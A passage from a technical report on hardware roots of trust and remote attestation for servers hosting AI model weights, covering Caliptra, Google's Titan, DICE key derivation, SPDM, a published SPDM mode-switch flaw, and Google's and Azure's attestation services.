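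This protection also depends on wiring. The host chip signals to Caliptra whether debugging is open, and the specification requires their debug states to match. If a chip maker left another debug path unconnected to this signal, Caliptra would not detect when that path was open.

Caliptra's firmware can also be updated while the server runs, which the project calls a hitless update. Cloud providers like these updates because they don't interrupt customers, but they complicate attestation. A chip that went from version A to version C might have run a vulnerable version B in between, and B could have left something behind in memory.

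Caliptra therefore keeps both a current measurement, which covers only the firmware now running, and a cumulative one, which covers every version since the last cold boot. The cumulative register works by the "extend" operation. In the toy hash with remainders after division by 97, let versions A, B and C have the measurements 41, 86 and 27:

| Update path | Calculation | Cumulative value |
|---|---|---|
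| A, then C | 0041 → 41, then 4127 → 53 | 53 |
| A, then B, then C | 0041 → 41, then 4186 → 15, then 1527 → 72 | 72 |

Both chips now run version C and report the same current measurement, 27. But their cumulative values differ, and version B cannot erase the evidence that it ran. To use this evidence, the verifier needs a log of the updates and a policy on which past versions to accept.

### The 2.1 release

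Version 1.0 of Caliptra dates from February 2024 and version 2.0 from April 2025, according to the project's slides (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra*, 2025). Version 2.1 followed in October 2025. A post on Microsoft's Azure blog, *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), gives the size of the complete subsystem as 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and for storing and moving keys.

Much of that cryptography is meant to protect against quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could forge the elliptic-curve signatures that most chips use now, and chips that enter service today may still be running when one exists. In Kelly's breakdown by component, Adams Bridge, the circuit for post-quantum algorithms, takes 521,368 gates, which is nearly a third of the total and more than four times as many as Caliptra's main processor.

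Adams Bridge produces ML-DSA signatures, which cryptographers expect to withstand a quantum computer. Caliptra 2.x puts both an ML-DSA signature and an elliptic-curve signature on each certificate, so a forger would have to break both. Version 2.0 introduced ML-DSA, and version 2.1 added ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for two parties to agree on a secret key. ML-KEM helps protect against an eavesdropper who records encrypted traffic now, hoping to decrypt it later.

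The other main addition is OCP L.O.C.K., which manages the keys of drives that encrypt their own contents. Microsoft developed it with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm. According to CHIPS Alliance (2025), it isolates the keys in hardware and supports "attested secure erase", in which the drive can provide evidence of an erasure. A weight owner leaving a cloud provider would want this evidence for any copies left on the provider's drives. L.O.C.K. has no effect on the decrypted copy in an accelerator's memory.

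Work has since moved to version 2.2. The CHIPS Alliance (2026) programme for the Open Compute Project's October 2026 summit lists a talk on sending boot firmware to Caliptra over USB and another on having Caliptra supply the encryption keys for a chip's memory and its links to other chips. The second would involve Caliptra much more closely in protecting weights while a model runs.

### What the open design allows outsiders to check

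Anyone can read Caliptra's circuit code and firmware, which is unusual for a security chip. The project also publishes its test programs and coverage reports, which show how much of the design the tests exercised. Before each release, engineers must complete a written verification plan, and the design must pass several automated checks for errors. Outside firms apply formal methods to the circuits as well.

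Security firms have also reviewed the design. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) describes a Microsoft-commissioned assessment of version 0.9 that included the ROM and the first firmware to run after it. The timing was useful because version 1.0 was not yet final and the project could still correct the ROM.

The slides from CHIPS Alliance also list audits of the circuit code, ROM and firmware under OCP SAFE, the Open Compute Project's security review programme. A device maker hires an approved reviewer to examine the code and publish a short signed report, which contains the hash of the reviewed firmware and describes any remaining vulnerabilities. A verifier can compare this hash with the one in a chip's attestation. A match shows that an independent reviewer has examined the firmware on that chip, which a maker's signature alone cannot show.

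Anybody can contribute to Caliptra, but its four founding companies settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so any three of them can overrule the fourth. The founders also license the Caliptra trademark. Chip makers may modify the code for free (Shah, 2024, *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon*), but to use the trademark on the full subsystem, they must keep its main hardware blocks unchanged.

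The specification leaves a good deal to the chip maker:

- fitting the design to a particular factory's manufacturing process
- physical countermeasures in the chip's layout, and the analogue circuits
- testing and initialising each chip after manufacture
- certification against government or industry standards

It also excludes the operational security of the factory, where each chip receives its secret. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* offers advice on this, but chip makers don't have to follow it to use the trademark. Two chips could therefore carry the Caliptra name and run identical code even if one maker guarded the secrets well and the other let a contractor copy them.

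Even with open code, a customer can't easily inspect a finished chip to confirm that it matches the published design. Reviews of Caliptra don't cover the firmware that a chip maker writes for its MCU, or the much larger amount of firmware that runs on the accelerator itself. Openness makes an undiscovered flaw in the common block less likely, but it is weaker evidence about the security of any particular GPU.

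### Which chips contain Caliptra

Public information about Caliptra covers plans much more than products. In its early account, SemiAnalysis reported that Google and Microsoft aimed to have Caliptra in their own chips in 2024, with AMD soon after, and expected both cloud companies to require it of their suppliers. In April 2024, Shah gave a later date, writing that the first chips would reach the market in 2026 and that Google was integrating Caliptra into its own designs. CHIPS Alliance lists Google's and Microsoft's own chips and AMD's server products as committed to using Caliptra, but does not identify which models have shipped.

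Axiado, which makes control chips for server boards, offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its Trusted Control/Compute Unit family. It has demonstrated the combination with servers based on AMD's EPYC Genoa and Turin processors. Caliptra was in Axiado's chip, so the demonstration is not evidence that the AMD processors contain it.

It is less clear whether AMD's newest products use Caliptra. In July 2026 AMD (2026) launched its MI400 series of AI accelerators with a post that lists secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs but does not mention Caliptra. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* (2026) reports that AMD's new server processor, Venice, which is already in production, has an enhanced root of trust with post-quantum algorithms. That would fit Caliptra, but the article doesn't name it and also mentions RSA, an older signature method that Caliptra doesn't use to check firmware.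 At least part of Venice's root of trust is therefore probably AMD's own. A launch post can easily omit a component this small, so neither source rules Caliptra out.

NVIDIA matters most for hosted weights because so many AI servers use its GPUs. Although NVIDIA helped found Caliptra, ABI Research's *How open source frameworks are quietly* describes it as keeping a proprietary root of trust for each family of chips. Someone renting a server with eight NVIDIA GPUs cannot assume that the published Caliptra code measures those GPUs.

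The cloud providers' statements about Caliptra are imprecise. Bryankel wrote in October 2025 of "broad adoption", and Google describes Caliptra in the present tense as part of its hardware architecture, for chips "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs", but neither names a specific product. Google's text dates from September 2024, more than a year before the first chips were due, so it probably describes a design that Google was moving towards. A customer who needs to know whether a chip includes Caliptra should ask for the exact model and for an attestation that chains to a Caliptra identity.

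### Caliptra beside Titan and OpenPRoT

Google's architecture uses Caliptra and Titan together because they cover different failures. Titan sits on the wires to the flash and can block or repair firmware and revoke old versions. On Google's latest boards, one working Titan can rebuild the firmware of the entire machine. Caliptra can do little of this in passive mode, but it is inside the package and can report what the chip received.

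Google wants both because it distrusts every connector, cable and circuit board between its chips. If an attacker interferes with the wires between Titan and a processor, the processor's own measurement should no longer match the firmware that Titan approved. A verifier can catch this if it collects evidence from both.

The OpenPRoT project is building similarly open firmware for the root-of-trust chip on the board. The firmware is meant for chips from different manufacturers and has common services for attestation, updates and recovery. A board chip running it could supply the update and recovery functions that passive Caliptra lacks. Unlike Caliptra, OpenPRoT doesn't include a chip design, so its firmware may run on a chip whose design is secret.

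OpenTitan's open chip design can fill that gap. Google uses OpenTitan in its Titan line, and lowRISC's *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks first production deployment* (2026) reports that deployment in Google's data centres was under way and expected to finish later that year. It also notes that Caliptra reuses some of OpenTitan's circuits. More people examine each circuit when it is shared, but a flaw in one could affect both the chip on the board and Caliptra in the processor, which weakens the case for treating them as independent checks.

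## Device identity and keys tied to firmware

A valid signature on an attestation proves only that it was signed with a particular private key. An attacker can generate a key pair on a laptop and sign any measurements the verifier would accept. The verifier therefore needs evidence that the private key is inside a genuine chip, and that the chip could use the key only while running the firmware described in the attestation.

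Chip makers establish each chip's identity by giving it a secret at the factory and recording or certifying the matching public key. The chip ties its keys to its firmware by computing them from that firmware.

### DICE: mixing a secret with a hash

The usual way to tie keys to firmware is the Device Identifier Composition Engine, or DICE. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) starts from a unique device secret (UDS), a random number that belongs to one chip. At every reset, DICE hashes the first code that the chip is about to run, which the standard calls the first measured code (FMC), and combines this hash with the secret:

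CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

The result is a new secret, the compound device identifier (CDI). HMAC is a keyed hash, so nobody can compute the CDI without the key, which here is the UDS. Nobody can recover the UDS from the CDI either, even if they know the firmware's hash. The standard also allows a plain hash, H(UDS || H(FMC)), but warns that this gives only about half as many bits of security for the same hash algorithm.

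The chip can then use the CDI as the seed for a key pair. The same seed always gives the same pair, so the chip can recreate its private key at each boot instead of storing it.

DICE must block access to the UDS before the first measured code runs and keep it blocked until the next reset. Otherwise, malware could read the UDS, hash a copy of the approved firmware and compute the approved CDI. With the UDS blocked, malware that replaces the firmware gets only the CDI that corresponds to its own hash.

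Firmware bugs can still leak a CDI, and whoever obtains it can impersonate the chip. Patching the leaking firmware changes the firmware's hash and therefore the CDI, which makes the stolen CDI obsolete. The chip then has a new key, which somebody may need to certify.

DICE doesn't measure itself, so updating it normally leaves the CDI unchanged. Because the standard lets a manufacturer make such updates after sale, a verifier has to trust the manufacturer's update process. The manufacturer may also know the UDS, depending on how the secret got into the chip. If it kept a copy, it could compute every key that the chip derives from the UDS and the hashes of public firmware.

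### Caliptra's chain of keys

Caliptra repeats the DICE calculation several times, using the secret from each stage to compute the next. At each stage it also makes a key pair and obtains a certificate, a signed statement identifying the public key's owner. Caliptra's own firmware has two parts, a small first piece and the runtime firmware that answers attestation requests, and each part gets its own key.

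| Key | What its secret is computed from | Who certifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer identity (IDevID) | The unique device secret | The vendor's certificate authority at the factory |
| Owner identity (LDevID) | The manufacturer-identity secret and random bits that the owner burns into fuses | Caliptra's ROM, using the manufacturer-identity key |
| First-firmware key (FMC alias) | The owner-identity secret, the first firmware's hash and security settings | Caliptra's ROM, using the owner-identity key |
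| Runtime key (RT alias) | The first-firmware secret and the runtime firmware's hash | The first firmware, using its own key |
| Leaf key | The runtime secret and the measurements of the rest of the chip | The runtime firmware, using the runtime key |

The manufacturer identity lasts for the life of the chip. Its certificate expires on 31 December 9999, and the vendor can't renew it. According to CHIPS Alliance, the ROM uses the manufacturer-identity key to sign the owner identity's certificate and then erases the key from its working store. It then uses the owner-identity key to certify the first firmware and erases that key too. By the time any changeable firmware runs, both private keys are gone until the next cold boot, so a bug in that firmware cannot expose them.

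With this arrangement, the chip can also certify the new keys that come with a firmware update itself during boot, without going back to the vendor.

### One changed byte

The toy hash from earlier shows how a change spreads. It joins two numbers and takes the remainder after division by 97. Suppose the device secret is 58, a fixed label in the ROM is 11 and the owner's random bits are 62. The measurements are 41 for the first firmware, 27 for the runtime firmware and 90 for the accelerator's own firmware. Changing one byte of the first firmware changes its measurement from 41 to 86.

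| Secret | Approved firmware | One byte altered |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer identity | 5811 → 88 | 5811 → 88 |
| Owner identity | 8862 → 35 | 8862 → 35 |
| First firmware | 3541 → 49 | 3586 → 94 |
| Runtime | 4927 → 77 | 9427 → 18 |
| Leaf | 7790 → 30 | 1890 → 47 |

The manufacturer and owner identities stay the same, so the verifier still recognises the chip. Every key below them changes, including the runtime and leaf keys, even though the code at those two stages has not changed. If the altered byte were in the accelerator's firmware instead, only the leaf key would change.

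To pass as the approved version, the altered firmware would need the secret 49. It could compute 49 from 35, but the ROM has already overwritten 35, and the real HMAC prevents the firmware from recovering 35 from 94. Before the altered firmware ran, the ROM also put that firmware's measurement in the certificate for the first-firmware key and signed the certificate.

Caliptra's ROM rejects firmware without valid signatures, so a change in the firmware would normally come from a different signed version. The signature check accepts any signed version above the minimum, but the keys differ between versions, so a verifier can use them to tell the versions apart. The keys also help if an attacker bypasses the signature check but the firmware is still measured correctly, because the altered firmware would produce different keys.

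### Reading the chain from the top

A verifier who wants to check a Caliptra chip sends it a random number, and receives that number signed by the leaf key along with the certificates. CHIPS Alliance gives an order for examining them:

1. Decide whether the owner identity belongs to a trusted chip. The evidence can be the vendor's chain of certificates or a certificate that the owner issued.
2. Read the first firmware's measurement in its certificate, and stop if it isn't on the approved list.
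3. Do the same for the runtime firmware.
4. Read the leaf certificate, which includes Caliptra's cumulative measurement, and check the update log against it.
5. Confirm that the leaf key signed the random number, which shows that the evidence is fresh.

The order matters because each stage writes the certificate for the next. Malicious runtime firmware could put false measurements in the leaf certificate, but the first firmware wrote the runtime firmware's own certificate before handing over control.

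Step 4 catches a bad runtime version that the operator has since replaced without a restart. The bad version could have altered the stored measurements of other parts of the accelerator, and the good version would then report the altered values. A careful verifier would therefore discard those measurements and ask for a cold boot.

### Titan's factory and registry

All of this depends on step 1, because a verifier can recognise a genuine chip only if a reliable party has recorded its public key. Google records each Titan chip's public key before the chip leaves the factory.

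Google Cloud describes a secure room at the contractor that tests and packages the chips. It has a camera in each corner and a door meant to open only in operational emergencies, and nobody is inside while the machines work. Chips enter through an enclosure in the wall, and an automated handler connects each one to a device called the Scribe. The Scribe is itself a Titan chip, covered in epoxy with unique markings that would show tampering. The procedure for each new chip is as follows:

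1. The Scribe powers on the new chip and sends it the provisioning firmware.
2. The new chip checks this firmware against a public key in its ROM.
3. The new chip's random number generator produces a device secret, and the firmware burns it into the chip's fuses. The Scribe never learns the secret.
4. The new chip derives a key pair from the secret and puts the public key in a record called the personalization manifest. It authenticates the record with a "class key" built into its circuits.
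5. The Scribe collects the record and signs it with a key of its own.
6. Google stores the signed record in a registry.

When a server later joins Google's production network, Google checks the registry for the public key of the server's Titan chip. A counterfeit chip has no entry. Because every key is unique, Google can also reject a genuine Titan that shouldn't be in its data centres.

The Scribe's signature probably matters more than the class key, which is part of the circuit design and shared across chips. In its advice on Caliptra, CHIPS Alliance tells designers to assume that any shared key will become worthless within a number of quarters, because an attacker can extract it by destroying one chip, and nobody will notice the loss.

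A stolen Scribe would be hard to use because it holds its signing key only in memory that loses its contents without power. Each time it starts, it must fetch an encrypted copy of the key from a Google service, and only that Scribe can decrypt the copy. Google creates the copy offline when it first registers the Scribe, in a ceremony that requires k of n authorised people. If k were 3 and n were 5, two corrupt employees could not register a fake Scribe by themselves.

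The best feature of this design is that the chip generates its own secret, so there is no factory database of device secrets to steal. However, this account comes from Google, and Google's own systems consult the registry.

### Who certifies a Caliptra chip

Caliptra's specification lets vendors choose whether the chip generates its own device secret, an outside machine supplies it, or the two methods are combined. If an outside machine supplies the secret, a dishonest operator of that machine could copy it or put the same secret into several chips.

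The chip then asks the vendor for a certificate by producing a signing request that contains its public key. On Caliptra 1.0, an attacker between the chip and the vendor's signing system could substitute their own request and obtain a genuine certificate for a fake chip. Newer versions attach an HMAC to the request. In the sequence CHIPS Alliance recommends, the signing system checks the HMAC before issuing the certificate.

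Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, in *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, a set of slides by Google and Microsoft engineers, distinguish three business arrangements:

- A company that builds chips for its own use runs the factory process itself. It can sign the certificates there or store the requests and sign them later.
- A vendor that builds chips for one customer collects the requests and sends them securely to that customer, who signs them when the chips arrive.
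- A vendor that sells on the open market signs the certificates before shipping.

When developers use attestation to protect model weights, whom they rely on depends on who made the accelerator. They can trace an attestation from an accelerator sold on the open market to the chip's vendor, which is independent of the cloud provider. If the provider built or commissioned the accelerator, the attestation may trace back only to the provider.

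### Keys bound to a version number

Keys that change with every update are awkward for storing secrets, because a routine patch would make the stored data unreadable. CHIPS Alliance gives the example of a chip that boots version A of its processor microcode and then updates to B and C without restarting, so its leaf key reflects the sequence A, B, C. After a power cycle, the chip boots C directly and gets a different leaf key, which can't unlock the old secret. Before the power cycle, the system therefore has to have Caliptra predict the next leaf key, then encrypt the secret again so that the new key can unlock it.

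Titan avoids the problem by using keys that depend on a security version number, which rises only when an update fixes a vulnerability. Google explains that Titan's bootloader checks the firmware's signature, reads the version number and passes it to the key-derivation hardware. Firmware at version 7 can obtain the keys for versions 1 to 7 but not the key for version 8, so it cannot access a secret bound to version 8, even though it runs on the same chip and has a valid signature.

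Caliptra has a "key ladder" with the same property, and CHIPS Alliance documents the calculation. Suppose the highest possible version number is 10. At a cold boot, the ROM computes a starting key, K10, from the owner-identity secret. It then applies a one-way function F repeatedly:

K9 = F(K10), K8 = F(K9), K7 = F(K8)

The number of steps is the maximum version minus the firmware's version.

| Firmware version | Steps from K10 | Keys it can derive | Secret bound to version 8 |
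|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | K1 to K6 | Closed |
| 7 | 3 | K1 to K7 | Closed |
| 8 | 2 | K1 to K8 | Open |

Firmware at version 7 receives K7 and can apply F again to get K6, K5 and so on. It cannot feasibly get K8, because that would require reversing F. Version 8 receives K8 and can compute K7 from it, so it can read data that version 7 stored.

As a precaution, Caliptra limits the key ladder to the lowest firmware version that has run since the chip powered on. If a chip updates from version 7 to version 8 without restarting, it keeps only the keys up to K7 until the next cold boot.

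### After a flaw in the root of trust itself

If Titan's firmware has a serious bug, Google can no longer trust the component that reports what a machine is running. An attacker who controls the vulnerable firmware could sign a report falsely claiming that the patch is installed.

Version-bound keys let Google recover without trusting the firmware's reported version. Google releases version 8, then issues each machine a new credential (the key and certificate it uses to prove its identity to other machines) bound to version 8, and revokes the old one. A Titan chip still running version 7 can't decrypt the new credential, so any machine that can use it must have a Titan that booted version 8 or later. An attacker who later reinstalls version 7 loses access to the credential.

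The recovery applies only from then on, so an intruder who copied model weights or keys while version 7 was vulnerable still has them. The method also relies on the bootloader and key-derivation hardware underneath the firmware, and a flaw in either could give an attacker the later keys too.

Until recently, TPMs could not tie keys to their firmware version. In a 2024 conference talk, Fenner and Andersen, two Google engineers who lead working groups at the Trusted Computing Group, described new TPM commands that would let owners regain trust in a chip after a severe firmware flaw. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025), administrators previously had no cryptographic proof of which firmware a TPM was running. A TPM can now have a "firmware-limited" key, which it can use under only one firmware version.

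The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT10-11 Guidance* (August 2026) deals with two flaws in the reference code for TPMs. One of them, VRT10, lets an attacker make a TPM certify an outside key as though the TPM were protecting it. A verifier could then accept signatures from a key held in the attacker's software.

The second flaw, VRT11, leaks information through the time a TPM takes to decrypt with an RSA key. An attacker needs roughly one decryption per bit recovered. The guidance suggests a time limit as a stopgap. If a decryption takes 100 milliseconds, a limit of 100 seconds allows about 1,000 attempts, fewer than half the number needed to recover a 2,048-bit message.

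Patching TPM firmware is slow because each update needs both the TPM's maker and the server's maker. The host software that installs the update may also be compromised. A TPM with a firmware-limited identity key switches to a new, certified key when the patch takes effect, so an administrator can confirm the update remotely. For TPMs without this feature, the guidance refers to a separate protocol for checking the firmware version.

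### Owner-programmed entropy and first registration

Version-bound keys don't help if somebody copied the device secret before the chip reached its owner. An attacker with that secret can compute the manufacturer-identity key and use it to certify any keys they like, so a server anywhere could pose as the genuine accelerator.

Caliptra defends against this attack with what its specification calls field entropy, the random bits that feed the owner identity. The owner, normally the cloud provider, programs 32 bytes of it into fuses after the chip arrives. At the next reset, the chip computes a new owner-identity key from the manufacturer-identity secret and the new bits. The attacker has the secret but not the new bits, so they can't compute the key. The provider records the new public key and then accepts only keys that descend from it. The provider should also stop accepting any other owner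 identity certified by the manufacturer identity, or the attacker could present a new one.

First registration is still a weak point. The provider has never seen the new owner-identity key, and the key's only certificate comes from the manufacturer identity. An attacker who has the device secret can produce an equally valid certificate for their own key, then substitute that key for the chip's public key as it crosses the data-centre network. Both keys pass every cryptographic check, so the provider may permanently register the attacker's key.

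CHIPS Alliance therefore tells owners not to rely on the manufacturer's certificate alone, and to make registration resistant to remote man-in-the-middle attacks. It leaves the method to them, but a sensible one would be to read the key over a direct cable in a controlled room before the server joins any network. Google faces the same problem earlier and in a purpose-built place, because Titan's registration happens at the factory through a wired connection to the Scribe.

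A similar problem arises in the TPM guidance. Some TPMs have a certificate only for the RSA key that VRT11 exposes, and their owners may want to move to an uncertified elliptic-curve key. Owners can use the old key once to vouch for the new one, but they must take what the guidance calls a "leap-of-faith" that no attacker is exploiting the flaw at that moment. The guidance suggests doing this in a trusted environment, for example while IT staff install the patch.

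Field entropy also gives no protection if an attacker reads the fuses after the owner has programmed them, for instance while the chip is away for repair. Caliptra has no general service for revoking an owner-identity certificate, so CHIPS Alliance recommends keeping a list of accepted certificates or revoking an authority higher in the chain. Each fuse can be programmed only once, so a second-hand buyer may find none left. Programming them is also optional. A chip with blank fuses still has an owner identity, but it adds little protection against someone who already has the device secret.

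## Attesting a server with many chips

A chip can use DICE keys to prove its identity and which firmware it loaded, but its report covers only the code it measured. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) gives the example of a server in which one root of trust measures what booted on the main processor and another measures what booted on a network card. Neither root of trust has a record of the firmware that the other measured.

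A verifier that receives only the host processor's report has no evidence about the BMC, the GPU switches or the accelerators that hold the decrypted weights. It needs a report from every chip that matters for security and a list of the chips that should be present.

### An SPDM exchange, message by message

The chips in a server come from many makers, so they need a common way to report. DMTF, an industry body for server management, publishes a standard for this called the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). In SPDM, one component, the requester, sends requests to another, the responder. When a BMC checks a GPU, the BMC is the requester and the GPU is the responder.

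DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Architecture White Paper* (2024) explains the purpose of each exchange:

| Exchange | What the device returns | What this proves |
|---|---|---|
| Version, capabilities, algorithms | The SPDM versions and cryptographic methods it supports | Nothing yet about its identity |
| Digests | Hashes of its certificate chains | Nothing on its own, because the reply is unsigned and an attacker could replay it |
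| Certificate | A chain of certificates | That an authority vouches for a public key, though anyone can copy a certificate |
| Challenge | A signature covering a fresh random number and the earlier messages | That the device holds the private key and gave the earlier replies |
| Measurements | Hashes of its firmware and settings, signed on request | Which firmware and settings the device reports |

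An attacker who changes a GPU's firmware and replays its old replies passes the digest and certificate checks but fails the challenge, because the old signature doesn't cover the new random number.

A newly signed measurement may still be old, because some devices can't recompute their measurements on request. The requester has to reset these devices to get new measurements. Other devices are too simple to sign their measurements, and DMTF advises requesters to think carefully before trusting unsigned ones. A strict operator would refuse unsigned measurements, at least from any device that handles model weights.

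SPDM can also report debug settings. DMTF recommends that a device change one of its measurements when somebody enables debugging and keep it changed until the next reset. An insider who opens the debug port and closes it again would then still leave evidence for any check before that reset.

The requester gets the expected values from a reference list, by a trusted route that SPDM does not define. The software that implements SPDM on the device must also be sound. According to DMTF, SPDM itself cannot detect a compromise in that software, because the compromised code helps produce the evidence.

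### Formal analyses and the mode-switch attack

*Formal Analysis of SPDM* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2023) presents the first formal models of SPDM 1.2.1. It uses Tamarin, a program that tries to prove that a protocol has a security property even when an attacker can read, drop and insert messages. Tamarin can produce an attack if the property is false. It assumes the underlying cryptography is perfect.

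The 2023 work split SPDM into four models, one for device attestation and one for each of three ways to set up a protected session. All four passed verification. In *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, Cremers, Dax and Naska (2024) covered all four parts in a single model with 71 rules, compared with 22 to 41 in the earlier models. Using Tamarin, they found an attack on the combination, which they had expected to be secure.

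The attack mixes two ways of starting a session. In certificate mode, the two sides agree on a secret through a key exchange, and the device proves its identity with a certificate. The requester has to prove its own identity only if the device demands it. In pre-shared-key mode, both sides received the same secret key in a secure environment during manufacture, so knowledge of the key proves identity in both directions. An attacker with no keys at all can do the following:

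1. The attacker starts a session in certificate mode, and both sides compute the same temporary keys.
2. The attacker sends the closing message of pre-shared-key mode, authenticated with those temporary keys.
3. The device checks the message against the keys it has stored, which match. It concludes that the attacker knows the pre-shared key.

The device now treats the attacker as its authenticated partner. The attack fools the device and not the verifier, so it doesn't let anyone forge the device's measurements. The damage depends on what the device lets an authenticated partner do, such as change its settings.

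Cremers and colleagues ran the attack successfully on libspdm, DMTF's reference implementation, and found that a Rust version was vulnerable too. The flaw received a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. According to Intruder's vulnerability listing, it affects devices that support both kinds of session with mutual authentication. The listing identifies versions before 2.3.1 as vulnerable, but the researchers demonstrated the attack on 2.3.1, so that version should count as vulnerable too.

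The fix is for the device to record which mode a session started in and reject the closing message of the other mode. DMTF has added this check to the standard and the library. With the fix in the model, Tamarin proved the main properties, including measurement integrity, in under three hours. Measurement integrity guarantees that the device sent any measurements a requester accepts from it, but not that those measurements are true.

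Cremers and colleagues still worry that manufacturers can add their own SPDM requests, since a badly designed one could undo most of the guarantees. They also worry that devices short of memory may keep certificates from old connections and never recheck whether they have expired.

libspdm also had a more ordinary bug. A device tells the requester how long its cryptographic operations may take by sending an exponent, and the timeout is 2 to that power in microseconds. According to Vulners' *CVE-2023-32690*, older versions accepted any exponent. A value of 40 would mean a wait of nearly 13 days. A malicious card could use this to stall the check, but not to pass it. Version 2.3.3 has a patch.

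### Google's signed policy for each machine

SPDM lets a verifier question one device. Google's system decides whether a whole machine may work, using a signed file called a policy that is specific to that machine. For each root of trust in the machine, the policy lists:

- the root certificate that its signatures must trace back to
- its unique hardware identity
- the firmware it should be running
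- the expected measurement for each boot stage it reports
- its name and its physical location in the machine

When technicians assemble or repair a machine, Google's management software records which roots of trust the machine should contain. It combines this record with a list of the programs and firmware meant for the machine, then generates and signs the policy.

Google stores each machine's signed policy on the machine itself, which can't change the policy without invalidating the signature. Google does this so that the verifier, which is part of the service that assigns jobs, doesn't have to query a database before each job. If it did, a database outage could stop work across the data centre.

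The machine could still present an old policy with a genuine signature, so every policy has a unique revocation number. Suppose policy 1207 allows a GPU firmware version that is later found to be vulnerable. Google issues policy 1208 with the fixed version and revokes 1207. An attacker who restores both the old firmware and the old policy fails, because 1207 is on the revocation list.

Verifiers keep their own copies of this list, and Google sends out updates in the background. A verifier would still accept 1207 until it received the latest update. Google can push urgent updates quickly, but some delay remains because verifiers don't depend on a central service.

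The check itself runs at set points, including just before the machine receives work:

1. The verifier fetches the policy from the machine, then checks its signature and revocation number.
2. It sends a request with a fresh random number for each root of trust.
3. A component on the machine, such as the BMC, passes each request to the right chip and returns the signed replies.
4. The verifier checks each signature, the chip's identity, the chip's firmware and the random number.
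5. It compares the measurements with the policy.

Google gives the BMC no authority in this process. A compromised BMC can withhold a reply, which makes the machine fail attestation, but it can't alter one without breaking the signature. This matters because the BMC is connected to many parts of the server and intruders have often targeted it. The requests may travel over PCIe, USB, SPI or several management connections, and the verifier doesn't have to trust any of them.

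If every chip passes, the machine receives short-lived credentials and can start work. If any check fails, Google gives the machine no customer jobs until it passes. Google also alerts its repair system, which tries to reinstall the software automatically.

Google says that most attestation failures come from bugs in software rollouts rather than attacks. When failures rise during a rollout, Google's systems automatically halt it and alert engineers, who can reverse it or send out a corrected version. Without this halt, a bad update could make thousands of machines fail their security checks and take them out of service.

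It also means that a failed attestation is weak evidence of an attack. If an intruder's changes cause a failure during a faulty rollout, that failure would be one among many, and an automatic reinstallation might erase the traces. Jobs are safe either way, because a machine that fails attestation can't receive any, but Google could lose the chance to learn how the intruder got in.

### Azure's Host Attestation Service

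Microsoft's Host Attestation Service runs in a locked-down part of every Azure cluster and examines each host before the host may work with customer data. A host that fails loses all communication with the rest of Azure, and Microsoft repairs it only after it finishes investigating the failure. This is slower than an automatic reinstallation, but it preserves more evidence. Microsoft doesn't say how many failures turn out to be faulty updates.

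The host sends its boot log to the service, which can check it against the TPM's registers. Among other things, the service looks for changes to the lists that secure boot uses. Secure boot, the PC industry's form of verified boot, has one list of trusted signatures and another of revoked ones. An attacker who added a key to the trusted list could run their own boot loader while secure boot still worked normally. But the added key would change the list's hash, so the host would fail attestation.

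The service also checks who has permission to change those lists and confirms that debugging was off at boot. A separate policy controls which drivers may run after the operating system starts. Violations trigger an alert to Microsoft's security team.

Cerberus's role in this process is less clear. Azure's firmware documentation says that Cerberus sends its measurements to the Host Attestation Service, but Microsoft's description of the service names only a TPM as the root of trust. Perhaps Cerberus covers the firmware on the board and the TPM covers the later boot stages. Kelly lists Caliptra and a secure control module among the parts of Azure's 2025 hardware design but doesn't explain how their reports reach the service. None of Microsoft's examples of measurements involves an accelerator.

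### What accelerators report

NVIDIA's GPUs have the best-documented attestation reports. According to Red Hat (2026), Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have an on-chip root of trust that checks the GPU's firmware before the operating system can communicate with the GPU. The next generation, Rubin, is due to have the same protection.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how the GPU then proves what it is running. Each GPU has an identity key in its fuses and derives a second key for signing reports, as in DICE. A verifier collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from NVIDIA's driver, and checks with an online NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked. It then retrieves the signed report and compares the measurements with the expected values.

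The verifier in this account runs inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects from the cloud provider's software. The security firm CENSUS tested such a machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU on Google Cloud. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) found that the GPU's report covers its boot firmware, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads into it, but not the driver itself, which runs on the host processor. A malicious driver could interfere with the SPDM session, so the verifier also needs evidence from the processor's side. Intel likewise says a GPU is not a complete protected environment on its own.

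CENSUS noted that NVIDIA's driver doesn't use pre-shared keys, which makes the mode-switch attack less of a concern. But the flaw was in the responder, so the attack depends on whether the GPU's firmware would accept a pre-shared-key session.

A cloud operator also needs to check GPUs without relying on a customer's virtual machine. Redfish, DMTF's standard interface for managing servers, can request a component's SPDM measurements. Google has contributed extensions that let a verifier elsewhere in the data centre request them through the BMC.

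Much less is public about other accelerators. Google's attestation document describes a general method, using a processor and a network card as its example, and gives no measurements for a TPU. AWS says that the Nitro Controller checks all other system firmware but doesn't describe a report from its Trainium chips. AMD's launch post for the MI400 series lists secure boot, which alone gives a remote verifier nothing to examine. Engineers from AMD, Google and NVIDIA helped write DMTF's white paper, which shows that the companies are interested in SPDM but not which of their chips use it.

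Rack-scale systems have more components to attest. Lattice Semiconductor's *What is SPDM?* argues that AI data centres now install equipment by the rack, with computing, networking, power and cooling parts from separate suppliers. Lattice sells chips for this market, so it has reason to stress the problem, but a simple calculation shows that failures become more likely as components are added. Suppose each component has a 0.1% chance of failing attestation for some harmless reason, independently of the others. A server with 15 components would pass about 98.5% of the time, while a rack with 100 would pass only about 90%. An operator who requires every component to pass therefore needs very reliable updates.

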